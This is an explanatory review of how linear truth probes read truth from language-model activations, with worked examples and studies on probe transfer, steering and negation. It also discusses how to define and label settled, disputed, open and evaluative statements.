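# How language models represent settled and disputed claims, and what truth probes can tell apart

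## How a probe reads truth from a model's activations

A truth probe is a small classifier that uses the numbers a language model computes while processing a statement to score whether the statement is true. Researchers fit the probe to a trained model, using statements they already know to be true or false, without changing the model. Such probes are of interest because language models write false sentences as fluently as true ones. If a model's internal numbers separate true from false better than its text does, a probe could flag errors, and perhaps lies, that a reader would miss.

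Alain and Bengio (2016) introduced linear probes in *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*. They applied them to networks that classify images, and compared them to thermometers that measure the temperature at many places at once. Language researchers used similar classifiers to look for grammatical properties, such as a word's part of speech. Belinkov (2021), in *Probing Classifiers*, reviewed that work and its weaknesses, several of which also affect truth probes.

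### From a sentence to a list of numbers

Suppose a model is given the statement "The city of Riga is in Latvia." It first splits the statement into tokens, which are words, pieces of words or punctuation marks from a fixed vocabulary. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), Meta's technical report on its Llama 3 models, describes a vocabulary of 128,000 tokens. If each word and the full stop are one token each, the statement has eight tokens. The smallest model in the report, Llama 3 8B, turns each token into a list of 4,096 numbers and passes the lists through 32 layers.

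Each layer takes in the lists, computes an update and adds it to them. Part of the update comes from attention, which moves information between tokens. In models of this type, a token's list can draw on the tokens before it but not on those after it. The list for "Riga" therefore has no information about which country the sentence will name, while the list for the full stop can draw on the whole sentence. After the last layer, the model converts the final token's list into a probability for each of the 128,000 tokens that could come next.

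The list of numbers for one token after one layer is an activation. The Riga sentence produces 8 × 32 = 256 activations, just over a million numbers in all, and a typical truth probe uses only one of these activations. Most researchers take it from the last token, because by then attention has gathered information from the entire input (Poulis, Crovella and Terzi, *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, 2026). The Riga sentence follows the template "The city of X is in Y" from *The Geometry of Truth* (Marks and Tegmark, 2023). Marks and Tegmark preferred the closing punctuation mark to the last word, because activations at the last word sometimes clustered by the word itself, so that statements ending in "China" sat together whether they were true or false.

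### The formula and two ways to fill it in

A linear probe has one weight for each number in the activation. It multiplies each number by its weight, adds up the products and adds a constant, the offset:

score = h₁w₁ + h₂w₂ + … + h₄₀₉₆w₄₀₉₆ + b

In short form this is score = h · w + b, where h is the activation, w the list of weights and b the offset. The logistic function then squeezes the score into the range from 0 to 1:

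reading = 1 / (1 + e^(−score))

A score of 0 gives a reading of 0.5, a score of 2 gives 0.88, and a score of −2 gives 0.12. A reading above 0.5 counts as "true". The weights define a direction in the 4,096-dimensional space of activations, called the truth direction. The further an activation lies along it, the higher the score. The offset sets the point along that direction where "false" changes to "true".

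Logistic regression adjusts the weights and the offset until the total penalty over the labelled statements stops falling. The penalty for each statement is the negative logarithm of the probability that the probe gave to the correct label. A false statement with a reading of 0.6 gets a penalty of 0.92, and one with a reading of 0.99 gets 4.6, so confident mistakes add the most to the total. Most versions also penalise large weights, because a probe with thousands of weights and perhaps a thousand statements to learn from can fit chance patterns in its training set.

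The difference-in-means probe gets its direction without such a search, by taking the difference between the average activation for the true statements and the average for the false ones. The researcher can then set the offset so that the cut-off falls halfway between the two averages, as in *Investigating Linear Probe Robustness to Linguistic Register, Medical Specialty, and Corpus Shifts* (2026), a study of probes on medical questions.

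An example with invented numbers shows how the two methods can disagree. Suppose activations had two numbers instead of 4,096, and a researcher had three true and three false statements. The true ones average (4, 3) and the false ones (1, 2), so the difference-in-means direction is (3, 1). The midpoint between the averages is (2.5, 2.5). Its dot product with the direction is 3 × 2.5 + 1 × 2.5 = 10, so an offset of −10 puts the cut-off at the midpoint.

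| Statement | Activation | Difference-in-means score, direction (3, 1), offset −10 | Logistic-regression score, direction (2, −1), offset −2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| True | (3, 1) | 0 | 2.5 |
| True | (4, 3) | 5 | 2.5 |
| True | (5, 5) | 10 | 2.5 |
| False | (0, 0) | −10 | −2.5 |
| False | (1, 2) | −5 | −2.5 |
| False | (2, 4) | 0 | −2.5 |
| Riga (new) | (4, 2) | 4 | 3.5 |

If the Riga statement has the activation (4, 2), the difference-in-means probe gives it 3 × 4 + 1 × 2 − 10 = 4, a reading of 0.98. The logistic regression probe gives it 3.5, a reading of 0.97, so both classify it as true. But the difference-in-means probe cannot separate the true statement at (3, 1) from the false one at (2, 4), because both score exactly 0. This happens because the activations within each class are spread along the direction (1, 2), as they would be if some trait unrelated to truth, such as sentence length,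 changed both numbers. Logistic regression adjusts its direction until that trait no longer affects the score.

The size of a reading may also be misleading. Halving the difference-in-means direction and its offset lowers the Riga reading from 0.98 to 0.88 but changes no verdicts. Logistic regression does fit this scale, but only to its training statements, so even its reading of 0.98 need not mean a 98% chance that a different kind of statement is true.

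In real models the tilt can matter a good deal. Sadeghi and Becker (2026), in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, compared a series of directions, from the plain difference in means to one corrected for the spread within each class, which is closely related to logistic regression. They judged each by its AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen positive example scores higher than a randomly chosen negative one, where 0.5 is guessing. For truthfulness and sentiment in three models, the best corrected directions reached 0.96 to 0.98, while the plain difference in means reached 0.60 to 0.89. Cho, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *The Confidence Manifold*, found that distance to the two class averages scored within 0.02 of a trained probe across nine models. However, they first reduced each activation to a few dimensions chosen using the labels, which may already remove much of the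 irrelevant spread. Without that step, the difference in means reached 0.72 to 0.91.

### Testing a probe on statements it has not seen

The minimum test of a probe is to fit it on some labelled statements and score it on the rest. Marks and Tegmark fit on a random 80% of a dataset and test on the remaining 20%. Accuracy is the share of held-out statements that land on the correct side of the cut-off. AUROC depends only on how the probe ranks the statements, so a probe with a badly placed cut-off can have an excellent AUROC but poor accuracy.

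A high score may still reflect the probe's capacity to memorise. Belinkov describes a control in which researchers shuffle the labels and fit the probe again. If it does nearly as well on the meaningless labels, it was not measuring much in the model. Linear probes tend to pass this check better than more elaborate classifiers, which is one reason researchers accept their simplicity.

Held-out statements from the same dataset share its template and topic, so a probe can succeed on them by using any feature that accompanies truth there. A harder test is transfer, in which the probe is fitted on one set of statements and scored on a different set. Poulis and colleagues fitted probes on sentences like the Riga one at every layer of Llama 3.1 8B. From layer 4 on, the probes were almost perfect on new sentences of the same form. But on negated sentences ("The city of Paris is not in Australia"),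 the probes from layers 4 to 10 had an AUROC near 0, meaning they almost always ranked false statements above true ones. Probes from the middle layers worked on both forms. The early probes had presumably detected something like the association between a city and its country, which accompanies truth in the original sentences but falsehood in the negated ones.

Cho and colleagues found that probes also transfer poorly between datasets. They fitted probes on TruthfulQA, a set of 817 questions that invite common misconceptions, and tested them on three other question sets. The average AUROC across those sets ranged from 0.39 to 0.66, depending on the model. Fitting on several datasets at once raised it to between 0.73 and 0.91 in the five larger models, all instruction-tuned. On a further dataset, HaluEval, the TruthfulQA probes scored below chance, at 0.18 to 0.47, while a probe fitted on HaluEval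 itself reached 0.99. The HaluEval activations separated correct from incorrect answers along a direction almost perpendicular to the one the TruthfulQA probe used.

### Steering as a causal test

A probe that transfers well has found a pattern in the activations, but the model may not use that pattern. Belinkov treats this as a main limitation of probing, because the probe and the model are trained separately and the probe's success is a correlation.

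The usual next step is steering, in which the researcher adds a multiple of the truth direction to the activation while the model is running, lets the later layers compute from the altered numbers, and checks whether the output changes. Marks and Tegmark scale the addition so that, as measured by the probe, it turns the average false statement into the average true one. In the invented example, adding (3, 1) to the average false activation (1, 2) gives (4, 3), the average true activation. They place the statement in a prompt that ends "This statement is:" and compare the probabilities of "TRUE" and "FALSE" as the next word. On their scale, 0 means that the addition changed nothing, and 1 means that the model labelled false statements as true as confidently as it normally labels true ones.

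Any large enough push will disturb a model, so steering along a probe's direction has to be compared with equally large pushes in random directions. Cho and colleagues steered Alibaba's Qwen2-7B on 617 TruthfulQA questions that were not used to fit the probe. The model's error rate was 56% without steering, 61% when pushed against the probe's direction and 52% when pushed along it. Random directions changed the rate by less than one point. So the probe's direction plays a part in producing answers, but most of the errors remained even when the model was pushed along it.

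The direction that reads truth most accurately is often a poor one for steering the model. When side effects on unrelated text were equal, Sadeghi and Becker's most accurate truthfulness probes moved the model's answers only 21 to 64% as much as the plain difference in means did. The invented example suggests why. Adding (2, −1) to (1, 2) gives (3, 1), which the logistic-regression probe scores as fully true but which lies at the edge of the true statements instead of their centre.

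The difference in means does not always work for steering either. In *Perfect Detection, Failed Control*, Galeone, Ettorre and colleagues (2026) asked Gemma 2-2B, a small Google model, about real and invented entities, such as the capital of "Norlandia". The difference in means separated the two kinds perfectly, but adding it to the model's activations made the model fabricate more answers, not fewer. A failed steering test is therefore weak evidence against a probe's readings. A successful test shows that the direction affects the output, but not that it represents truth, because a direction for "most people believe this" could also push a model from "FALSE" to "TRUE".

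### The reading and the answer

A probe's reading can conflict with the model's own answer to a question. Li, Patel and colleagues (2023), in *Inference-Time Intervention*, reported a 40% difference on TruthfulQA between how accurately probes on LLaMA 7B classified answers and how accurately the model generated them. The two accuracies are not fully comparable, because a probe classifying answers as true or false would get about half right by guessing, while a model generating an answer has no such baseline.

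*Inside-Out* (Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues, 2025) made the comparison fairer by testing a probe and scores computed from the model's output probabilities on the same task, ranking correct answers above incorrect ones. Over about 1,700 factual questions, the probe did better by an average of 40% in relative terms, but the gap was 57% for Gemma and only 14% for Llama. For 9% of the questions, the probe ranked the correct answer first even though the model had not produced it once in 1,000 attempts.

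When a probe conflicts with a model's answer, the model's output scores may still contain most of the information the probe finds. In *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?*, Villuri, Shaik and Doboli (2026) gave a very small model 1,200 logical conclusions to check, half of them invalid. The model answered YES every time, while a probe separated valid from invalid conclusions with an AUROC of 0.96. The margin between the model's output scores for YES and NO separated them nearly as well, with an AUROC of 0.89, but YES scored too high relative to NO even when the conclusion was invalid. Moving the cut-off on that margin raised accuracy from 50% to 81% without access to the activations. Researchers ought to compare a probe with the output scores before concluding that a model has information that its outputs don't reveal.

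### When people disagree about the statement

Everything so far depends on labels that nobody contests. A researcher can look up Riga on a map and check whether a probe's reading of 0.98 is right. But the formula returns a number for any sentence, including "Raising the minimum wage reduces employment", which economists have debated for decades. In *Persona Perspectives*, Kozlowski, Mintz and Lee (2026) applied classifiers trained on uncontroversial statements to controversial ones.

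A high reading for the minimum-wage sentence might reflect the balance of the evidence, how often such sentences appear in the training text, or the view of one political camp. A reading near 0.5 is also ambiguous. In the invented example, the activations (3, 1) and (2, 4) are far apart, yet both score 0, which is the cut-off. With 4,096 numbers, far more combinations give that score. A statement could score 0 because people dispute it, because the training text didn't cover its subject, or because it is neither true nor false, and the score alone can't distinguish these cases. What does a truth probe's score mean when people disagree about a statement, and does anything in the activations mark the disagreement?

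## What makes a statement settled or disputed

The word "disputed" can describe the evidence about a statement, how much people's opinions on it differ, or a model's degree of belief in it. These often go together, but each can change while the others stay the same.

The evidence for a claim can change without changing expert opinion about whether it is true. For example, mathematicians had widely assumed for decades that the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers, was true, as Williams (2026) wrote in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*, but nobody had a proof until November 2026. People with the same evidence can also disagree. American liberals accept human-caused climate change more often than conservatives do, although both have the same temperature records.

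A model's answer about a statement can change even when neither the evidence nor people's opinions about it have changed. In *TruthEval*, Khatun and Brown (2024) gave Mistral 7B, a small open model, a statement that Canadian butter had become slower to soften in 2021, perhaps because of palm oil in cattle feed. The model answered yes when asked "Is this true?", but said the statement was inaccurate when the prompt added that the user believed it.

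Researchers measure all of these with nearly the same arithmetic. *Does Recursive Knowledge Construction Help Agents Verify Consensus Claims in Science?* (2026) uses a minority ratio for evidence. It takes the papers that support a claim and those that refute it, and divides the smaller number by the total:

minority ratio = min(supporting, refuting) / (supporting + refuting)

Eight papers against two give 0.2, and an even split gives 0.5. For opinion, Nguyen, Watts and Whiting (2025), in *A large-scale evaluation of commonsense knowledge in humans and large language models*, use a consensus score:

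consensus = 2 × |share who agree − 0.5|

Nguyen and colleagues' consensus score runs from 0 for an even split to 1 for unanimity. It equals 1 minus twice the minority ratio, except that it counts people instead of papers. They also apply the score to models, treating a model's probability of answering "yes" as the share who agree. Of 22 people, 19 agreed that "Experience is imperative to run a country", which gives a consensus of 0.73. GPT-3.5 answered yes with a probability of 95%, which gives 0.90.

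None of these counts can replace another. Papers differ in quality, and a neglected hypothesis may be right. The human shares come from about 23 people per statement, so an even split has a margin of error of roughly 20 percentage points. The models' probabilities were often close to 0 or 1, while human agreement varied far more from statement to statement. Nguyen and colleagues think the fine-tuning that turns a model into an assistant probably causes this. A model's near-certainty is therefore poor evidence that people agree.

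### Seven kinds of statement

| Kind | Example | Truth value | Who disagrees |
|---|---|---|---|
| Settled and accepted | Riga is in Latvia | True | Almost nobody |
| Settled but publicly disputed | Humans are the main cause of recent global warming | True | Large parts of the public |
| False but widely believed | The Great Wall of China is visible from the Moon | False | Often nobody, because few believers have heard the correction |
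| Open among experts | Magnetic fluctuations cause superconductivity in copper compounds | Not yet known | Physicists |
| Unknown but undisputed | The number of stars in the Milky Way is even | Not known, perhaps never | Nobody |
| Evaluative | Abortion is wrong | Philosophers disagree about whether it has one | Large parts of the public |
| Vague or dependent on political classification | Pristina is in Serbia | Depends on where one draws a line | Governments |

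A statement is settled if the evidence shows whether it is true and the relevant experts agree, whatever the public thinks. It is disputed if informed people or large groups disagree about it. Human-caused warming is both settled and disputed, because the relevant experts agree that it is happening but large groups of people do not. Calling a statement disputed is therefore not very informative unless the writer also says who disagrees.

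Scientists can disagree even when evidence is plentiful. For example, some copper compounds conduct electricity without resistance at temperatures that the standard theory cannot explain. In *Can LLMs extract scientific consensus?*, Cheng, He and colleagues (2026) found nine candidate mechanisms in the literature on superconductors but no broad consensus, despite decades of experiments. The papers that took a position supported 1.8 mechanisms on average, so labeling one mechanism "true" would not make the others false.

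Nobody has evidence about whether the number of stars is even, and nobody argues about it. A dataset that labels both this statement and the superconductivity one "unknown" doesn't distinguish missing evidence from conflicting evidence. The minority ratio does, because it is undefined when no paper takes a side. No paper took a side on 73 of the 279 claims in SciFact-Open, a collection of scientific claims matched to papers. But when the researchers trained a classifier on SciFact-Open's claims, they labeled both missing and conflicting evidence "insufficient".

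"Pristina is in Serbia" has nearly the same form as the Riga sentence, but no fact about Pristina's location would decide it. Governments that recognise Kosovo as a state call the sentence false, and Serbia calls it true. Vague words cause a similar problem without any politics. A man of 178 centimetres, for example, is neither clearly tall nor clearly not tall. *Philosophers on Philosophy* (Bourget and Chalmers, 2023) reports a 2020 survey of 1,785 philosophers, in which 52% of those who answered the question located vagueness in language. The usual version of that view leaves such cases undecided. Another 24% took the epistemic view, that there is a sharp cut-off which nobody can know. On that view, "he is tall" is either true or false but nobody can know which, as with the statement about the stars.

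"Raising the minimum wage reduces employment" is disputed for more than one reason. Economists disagree about the evidence, but the sentence also leaves open whether the increase is 2% or 100%. Specifying the size may resolve some of the disagreement.

### Whether evaluative statements can be true or false

Cognitivists hold that "Abortion is wrong" expresses a belief and can be true or false, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Cognitivism vs. Non-Cognitivism* explains. Cognitivists include moral realists, who think that many moral statements are true, and error theorists, who think that all of them are false because they attribute moral properties that nothing has. They also include some subjectivists, who think that "wrong" means something like "disapproved of by me or my society", so the same sentence can be true from one speaker and false from another. Non-cognitivists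 think that the sentence doesn't describe anything but expresses an attitude, much as booing does, or issues a kind of command. Quasi-realists, such as Simon Blackburn, start from this position but try to justify the ordinary practice of calling moral statements true.

Non-cognitivists can point out that observation does not seem to decide moral questions, even when people agree on all the other facts. A standard reply is that someone can say "If lying is wrong, then getting your brother to lie is wrong" without condemning lying, yet the sentence combines with "lying is wrong" to give a valid argument. This is easier to explain if "wrong" describes lying than if it expresses disapproval. In the 2020 survey, 69% of philosophers accepted or leaned towards cognitivism and 21% non-cognitivism; 62% favoured moral realism and 26% opposed it. The survey also found that 82% considered abortion permissible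 in the first trimester. Bourget and Chalmers do not offer these majorities as a guide to the truth, since it is unclear whether philosophy converges on it. A researcher who labels "Abortion is wrong" as true, false or neither therefore takes a side in this debate. Leaving the sentence out of the training set only postpones the choice until someone applies the probe to it.

### How datasets draw the lines

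Khatun and Brown sorted 885 statements into six categories, with definitions that combine evidence, popularity and subject matter:

| Category | Definition in brief | Statements | Labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fact | Everyone believes it | 142 | All true |
| Conspiracy | Science, an investigation or majority opinion refutes it, but a small group believes it | 263 | All false |
| Controversy | Many people believe it and many do not | 173 | 123 unknown, 43 false, 7 true |
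| Misconception | Scientists have debunked it, but most people believe it | 102 | All false |
| Stereotype | It generalises about a group of people | 122 | All false |
| Fiction | It concerns fictional characters or events | 83 | 46 false, 37 true in fiction |

Khatun and Brown say these categories differ mainly in the ratio of believers to non-believers, but they did not measure that ratio, and they acknowledge that controversies and misconceptions are hard to tell apart. One of their facts is "Good luck charms don't work", which not everyone believes. Of the 173 controversies, 50 (29%) have a known answer. By this report's definitions, those 50 are settled but publicly disputed, while the other 123 could be open among experts or just hard to look up.

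The labels are also unevenly spread across categories. All the facts are true, and all the conspiracies, misconceptions and stereotypes are false, partly because Khatun and Brown rewrote some statements to give each category a typical answer. A classifier could therefore label 629 of the 885 statements correctly by recognising only the style of each category, without representing truth.

Nguyen and colleagues used 4,407 statements that online participants had rated as fact (1,602) or opinion (2,805). A fact was something that one can objectively demonstrate to be true, and an opinion was something that some people might hold true and others might not. Human-caused warming fits both definitions, because it can be demonstrated but some people don't believe it. The claim about the Great Wall is false, so nobody can demonstrate it to be true, and a rater might well rate it as opinion. Separate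 ratings in the same dataset come closer to isolating evaluative claims, because they distinguish statements about how the world is ("Hot things will burn you") from statements of value ("Treat others how you want them to treat you").

None of the ratings in that study measure whether a statement is true. The researchers scored a model by comparing its answer with the human majority's. This method suits a study of common sense, but it would count the Great Wall claim as correct in any sample where most people believed it.

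Collections of disputed statements often start from public controversy. *VAL-Bench* (2025) draws its issues from Wikipedia sections with headings such as "Criticism" and "Scandals", which a model screened for relevance to society. *MillStone* (2025) takes 107 debates from a site run by Encyclopaedia Britannica. One is about whether a vegetarian diet is better "for us and society", which depends on both nutritional evidence and a judgement about what matters. Kozlowski and colleagues used 360 statements in opposing pairs, and expected liberals to endorse one statement in each pair and conservatives the other. These expectations came from GPT-5-mini, and the researchers state that the expectations are not ground truth. Their topics include climate change and the integrity of elections, and one statement claims that massive voter fraud occurred in the 2020 US election. Investigations and courts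 found no such fraud, so this question is settled, and a probe that classifies the claim as false is correct.

Fact-checking datasets instead define disputed claims by the evidence. In CLIMATE-FEVER, a set of 808 claims about the climate, a claim is "disputed" if some passages support it and others refute it. *Consensus or Conflict?* (2025) reports that only 154 of the claims (19%) met that condition, even though the climate is among the most partisan subjects in American politics. This definition is closer to what scientists mean by an open question, although two passages can also conflict because one is out of date.

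*ConflictScore* (2026) goes furthest in merging the senses of the word. Its test set groups controversial questions, passages that contradict each other and ambiguous questions together as conflict. But an ambiguous question can have two correct answers without any disagreement, for example when two people share a name. This creates aleatoric uncertainty, which more evidence about either person would not remove.

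### Hard cases

The Riemann hypothesis moved from open to settled within about a day. On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof he had found with the company's model Claude. The proof was 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step. Yates (2026) noted that day in *AI may have helped solve the most famous problem in maths* that a claimed proof is not yet an accepted one. On 21 November the Lean and Mathlib communities certified the proof in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), a post on the Lean community blog. They had confirmed that Mathlib, Lean's main mathematical library, states the hypothesis correctly, that Alpöge's code compiles and proves exactly that statement, and that several independent checkers accept the proof.

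Mathematicians did not need to understand the proof for the hypothesis to count as settled. A day after the certification, Rubinstein's (2026) draft explanation for *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* ran to 265 pages and still relied on 13 hypotheses it did not prove. If expert belief alone made a statement settled, the Riemann hypothesis would have counted as settled decades earlier, so the definition must also require adequate evidence. The label "settled" also needs a date, because training text that ends before November 2026 presents the hypothesis only as an open problem, even though its truth value has not changed.

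Some open problems in mathematics may have no proof either way. The continuum hypothesis is the claim that no infinite set is larger than the set of whole numbers but smaller than the set of real numbers. Mathematicians have shown that it can't be proved or refuted from the standard axioms. In the 2020 survey, 38% of the philosophers who answered thought it had a determinate truth value anyway, and 29% thought it did not. Whether the hypothesis is "unknown" or "neither true nor false" is therefore itself disputed, and a researcher can't look up which is correct.

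"This model is conscious" is harder still to classify. In the same survey, 82% of philosophers rejected the claim that some AI systems of the time were conscious, and 3% accepted it. That majority doesn't settle the question, because the respondents had no agreed theory of consciousness to apply: 33% favoured functionalism, on which the right organisation could make a computer conscious, 22% dualism, and 13% the theory that conscious states are identical to brain states. Asked about future AI systems, 39% accepted that some would be conscious and 27% rejected it. The claim is therefore open among experts in a more basic way than the Riemann hypothesis, because mathematicians agree on what would count as a proof. The respondents were judging the AI systems of October 2020, not today's models, so a label for the claim has to name both the model and the date.

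## Evidence for a truth direction in uncontroversial statements

Researchers have mostly trained truth probes on statements that nobody contests. Marks and Tegmark set this pattern in experiments they posted in 2023 and published in 2024, and concluded that large enough language models represent the truth of factual statements along a direction in their activations. Later studies have confirmed that probes can find such directions, but their results differ on how many kinds of statement a single direction covers.

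### Choosing statements that nobody disputes

Marks and Tegmark required their main statements to be simple, uncontroversial and unambiguous. They wanted to study how a model represents truth, not how much it knows, so they chose statements that their models would almost certainly understand. Some gave the location of a city or the meaning of a Spanish word, and others compared numbers ("Sixty-one is larger than seventy-four"). They also negated the city and translation statements with "not", and joined pairs of city statements with "and" or "or".

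The rule limited the city statements to cities with more than 500,000 inhabitants, a name that no other listed city shared, and a location in a widely recognised country. Marks, who speaks Spanish, removed Spanish words with several good translations. Each country appeared about as often in the false city statements as in the true ones, so that a probe could not learn that statements ending in "China" are usually true.

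For a harder test, Marks and Tegmark added three less tidy collections from other researchers, with about 37,600 statements in all. One collection, CommonClaim, recorded which statements its human labellers had disagreed about. Marks and Tegmark dropped those statements, along with the ones the labellers considered neither true nor false. They had some material for a test on disputed statements, but it didn't suit their purpose.

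At least one disputed statement still made it into the data. Marks and Tegmark give "The city of Sevastopol is in Ukraine" as an example of a true statement. Most governments agree, but Russia annexed Sevastopol with the rest of Crimea in 2014 and considers it Russian territory. One such statement among more than a thousand hardly affects a probe.

### Separation and transfer

Marks and Tegmark used LLaMA-2 models, which Meta released in 2023, with 7, 13 and 70 billion parameters. To find where a model might represent truth, they had it label "The city of Chicago is in Canada" as true or false. They then replaced its activations, one at a time, with those from the same sentence about Toronto. The replacements that pushed the answer towards "TRUE" were at the city's name, at the end of the statement and just before the answer. The activations at the name probably represent the city, and those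 just before the answer already encode the word "true", so the end of the statement was the most likely place to find a representation of its truth.

Marks and Tegmark plotted these activations with principal component analysis, which finds the directions along which a set of activations varies most. The method doesn't use labels, so it can't separate true from false statements by fitting them. In the 13B and 70B models, the true and false statements in each curated set formed separate clusters along the top two directions. Truth was therefore among the largest differences between the statements, partly because the templates gave them the same form and topic, leaving little else to differ.

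True and false statements did not always separate along the same direction in different sets. In the 7B model, number comparisons clustered by surface features, such as whether they contained "eighty". In the 13B model, "larger than" and "smaller than" statements separated along opposite directions, while in the 70B model they separated along a shared one. City statements and their negations also separated along opposite directions in the early layers of the 13B model, but these directions became perpendicular in later layers and finally aligned.

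Poulis and colleagues measured the same progression in Llama 3.1 8B. At layer 7, a direction that reverses under negation explained about 38% of the truth-related variation in the activations, and a direction unaffected by negation explained about 10%. At layer 12 each explained about 33%, and in the middle layers the direction unaffected by negation explained more than the other. This fits Marks and Tegmark's suggestion that models compute word associations first and a more abstract feature, closer to truth, later.

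In the most impressive transfer result, Marks and Tegmark trained probes on "larger than" and "smaller than" statements about numbers together, and tested them on the Spanish translation statements. In the 13B and 70B models, the probes classified more than 95% of the translations correctly, whichever fitting method the researchers used. The two sets share almost no words or subject matter, so a feature specific to numbers cannot explain this accuracy.

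### Probable text and true text

Language models learn by predicting text, so the probes might simply detect how probable a sentence is. True sentences are often more probable than false ones. The log probability that LLaMA-2-70B gave a sentence correlated with its truth at r = 0.85 for the city statements and r = 0.95 for the translations.

Negation reverses the relationship between a statement's probability and its truth. After "The city of Paris is not in", the model assigns the highest probability of any country to "France", although that makes the sentence false. The correlation between probability and truth was −0.63 for negated city statements and −0.89 for negated translations.

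Marks and Tegmark used this reversal to test the probability explanation. They had an earlier LLaMA model generate 10,000 passages of non-factual text, each ending in either the most likely next token or the hundredth most likely. Probes trained to tell these endings apart did well on the translation statements, where probability and truth are correlated. On other sets, especially those where probable sentences tend to be false, they did worse than chance. Probes trained on true and false statements transferred much better, so they must have used more than the probability of the text.

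This argument worked because Marks and Tegmark had statements whose truth did not match their probability. They had no statements that separated truth from widespread belief, and they acknowledge that their experiments cannot distinguish the two.

### Making the model treat false statements as true

The steering experiments tested whether the model uses the directions, which Marks and Tegmark added for false statements and subtracted for true ones. Their measure, on which 0 means no change and 1 a complete reversal, uses the gap between the model's probabilities for "TRUE" and "FALSE". For false statements it is:

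effect = (gap after steering − gap before) / (usual gap for true statements − gap before)

Suppose the gap is −0.8 for false statements and 0.8 for true ones. If steering raises the gap for false statements to 0.56, the effect is 1.36 / 1.6 = 0.85. The table gives the effects on Spanish translation statements, which were not in any probe's training data.

| Training statements | Fitting method | 13B, false to true | 13B, true to false | 70B, false to true | 70B, true to false |
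|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cities | Logistic regression | 0.13 | 0.19 | 0.55 | 0.99 |
| Cities | Difference in means | 0.77 | 0.90 | 0.58 | 0.89 |
| Cities and negations | Logistic regression | 0.33 | 0.52 | 0.61 | 1.00 |
| Cities and negations | Difference in means | 0.85 | 0.97 | 0.81 | 0.95 |
| Larger than, smaller than | Difference in means | 0.26 | 0.53 | 0.66 | 1.03 |
| Probable and improbable text | Logistic regression | 0.05 | 0.08 | 0.18 | 0.46 |
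| Probable and improbable text | Difference in means | 0.70 | 0.54 | 0.68 | 0.27 |

A direction learned from cities could therefore reverse most of the model's answers about Spanish words. But in the last row, a direction learned from probable and improbable text, which classifies truth badly, had an effect of 0.70 on false statements in the 13B model, not far below the 0.85 for the best truth direction. Marks and Tegmark suggest this is because truth and probability are so strongly correlated for translations. If so, the steering results are weak evidence that the model uses truth instead of probability, and the case against the probability explanation depends mainly on the transfer results. Steering the model on negated translations would have been a better test.

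### Logic, counting and arithmetic

Critics had found that earlier probes failed on negated statements. *Probing the Geometry of Truth* (Bao, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) argued that these failures came more from the models than from the probes. The researchers trained probes on affirmative statements about six topics and tested them on the negations. The probes did better than chance on none of the topics in Llama-2-7B, four in Llama-3.1-8B and all six in Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct. These counts are weak evidence of how accurate the probes were, because an AUROC just above 0.5 was enough to count as success.

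Bao and colleagues trained probes on single statements in Llama-3.1-8B. The probes also worked on statements joined by "and" or "or", though less well on "or" statements for three of the topics. To test whether a probe could separate true from false statements by itself, they replaced the model's weights with random numbers. The AUROC on one topic fell from 1.0 to between 0.50 and 0.58, so the probes relied on something the model had learned.

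Truth probes have more difficulty with statements that a model cannot check by recalling a fact. Poulis and colleagues used sentences such as "Exactly 2 of the following cities are in Germany: Athens, Paris, Munich, Beijing, Dortmund." At layer 25 of Llama 3.1 8B, probes trained on simple city statements did much worse on these counting statements than on negated or joined statements. Even a probe trained on two-city counting statements reached only 0.57 on the five-city ones. A probe trained on the five-city statements reached 0.82, so the activations contained the information, but along a different direction. Transfer to arithmetic also fell quickly once an equation had more than one operation.

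A probe's score also depends on whether the prompt asks the model to judge the statement. Poulis and colleagues compared probes trained on bare statements with probes trained on the same statements after the question "Is the following correct?" For simple, negated and joined statements about cities, the two directions were almost perpendicular, but probes trained with differently worded instructions had closely aligned directions. Probes trained on simple arithmetic also transferred better to factual statements when the prompt asked for an evaluation.

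### One direction or many

Azizian, Kirchhof and colleagues (2025) drew the most sceptical conclusion, in *The Geometries of Truth Are Orthogonal Across Tasks*. They had Qwen 2.5 7B answer questions from seven datasets, ranging from trivia to biology and mathematical word problems. For each dataset, they trained a probe to predict whether the model's answer was correct. The probes transferred between sets of general-knowledge questions but mostly failed to transfer between other pairs of datasets. Most pairs of probe directions had a cosine similarity below 0.5, on a scale where 1 means parallel and 0 means perpendicular.

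"Orthogonal" is too strong here. A cosine of 0.5 is an angle of 60 degrees, while two random directions in the model's 3,584-dimensional activations typically have a cosine within about 0.02 of zero, so two probe directions with a cosine well below 0.5 can still be far more similar than chance would produce. These probes also judged answers the model had generated, not statements it was given. A signal of how difficult a question is for the model would help predict errors in those answers, and that signal may differ between arithmetic and trivia even if the model represents the truth of given statements in a uniform way.

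Directions can transfer well even when the cosines between them are low. *Correctness Is a Direction* (Armstrong, Ayoobi and colleagues, 2026) compared directions for science questions, biology questions and TruthfulQA in five models with 1 to 8 billion parameters. Most cosines were below 0.17. Yet in Qwen-2.5-1.5B, the science direction improved accuracy on biology questions by 20 percentage points over choosing the most probable answer, while the biology direction gave no improvement. Armstrong and colleagues attribute the biology direction's result to the small and noisy set of biology examples. Such noise also pushes cosines towards zero, so two estimated directions can look unrelated even when the underlying ones are similar.

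Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026), in *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, identified another problem with the measure. Ordinary cosine similarity treats every dimension equally, but their activations, which had 8,192 dimensions, varied along fewer than 100 directions to any real extent. They therefore weighted the comparison by how much the test activations vary:

weighted cosine = uᵀΣv / √(uᵀΣu × vᵀΣv)

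Here u and v are the two probe directions and Σ is the covariance matrix of the test activations. Suppose each activation has two components that vary independently, with variances of 100 and 0.01. The directions (1, 3) and (1, −3) have an ordinary cosine of −0.8, so they look nearly opposed. Their weighted cosine is 99.91 / 100.09, or 0.998, because both probes' scores depend almost entirely on the first component. Across pairs of datasets, the weighted cosine explained 98% of the variation in how well probes transferred, compared with 56% for the ordinary cosine.

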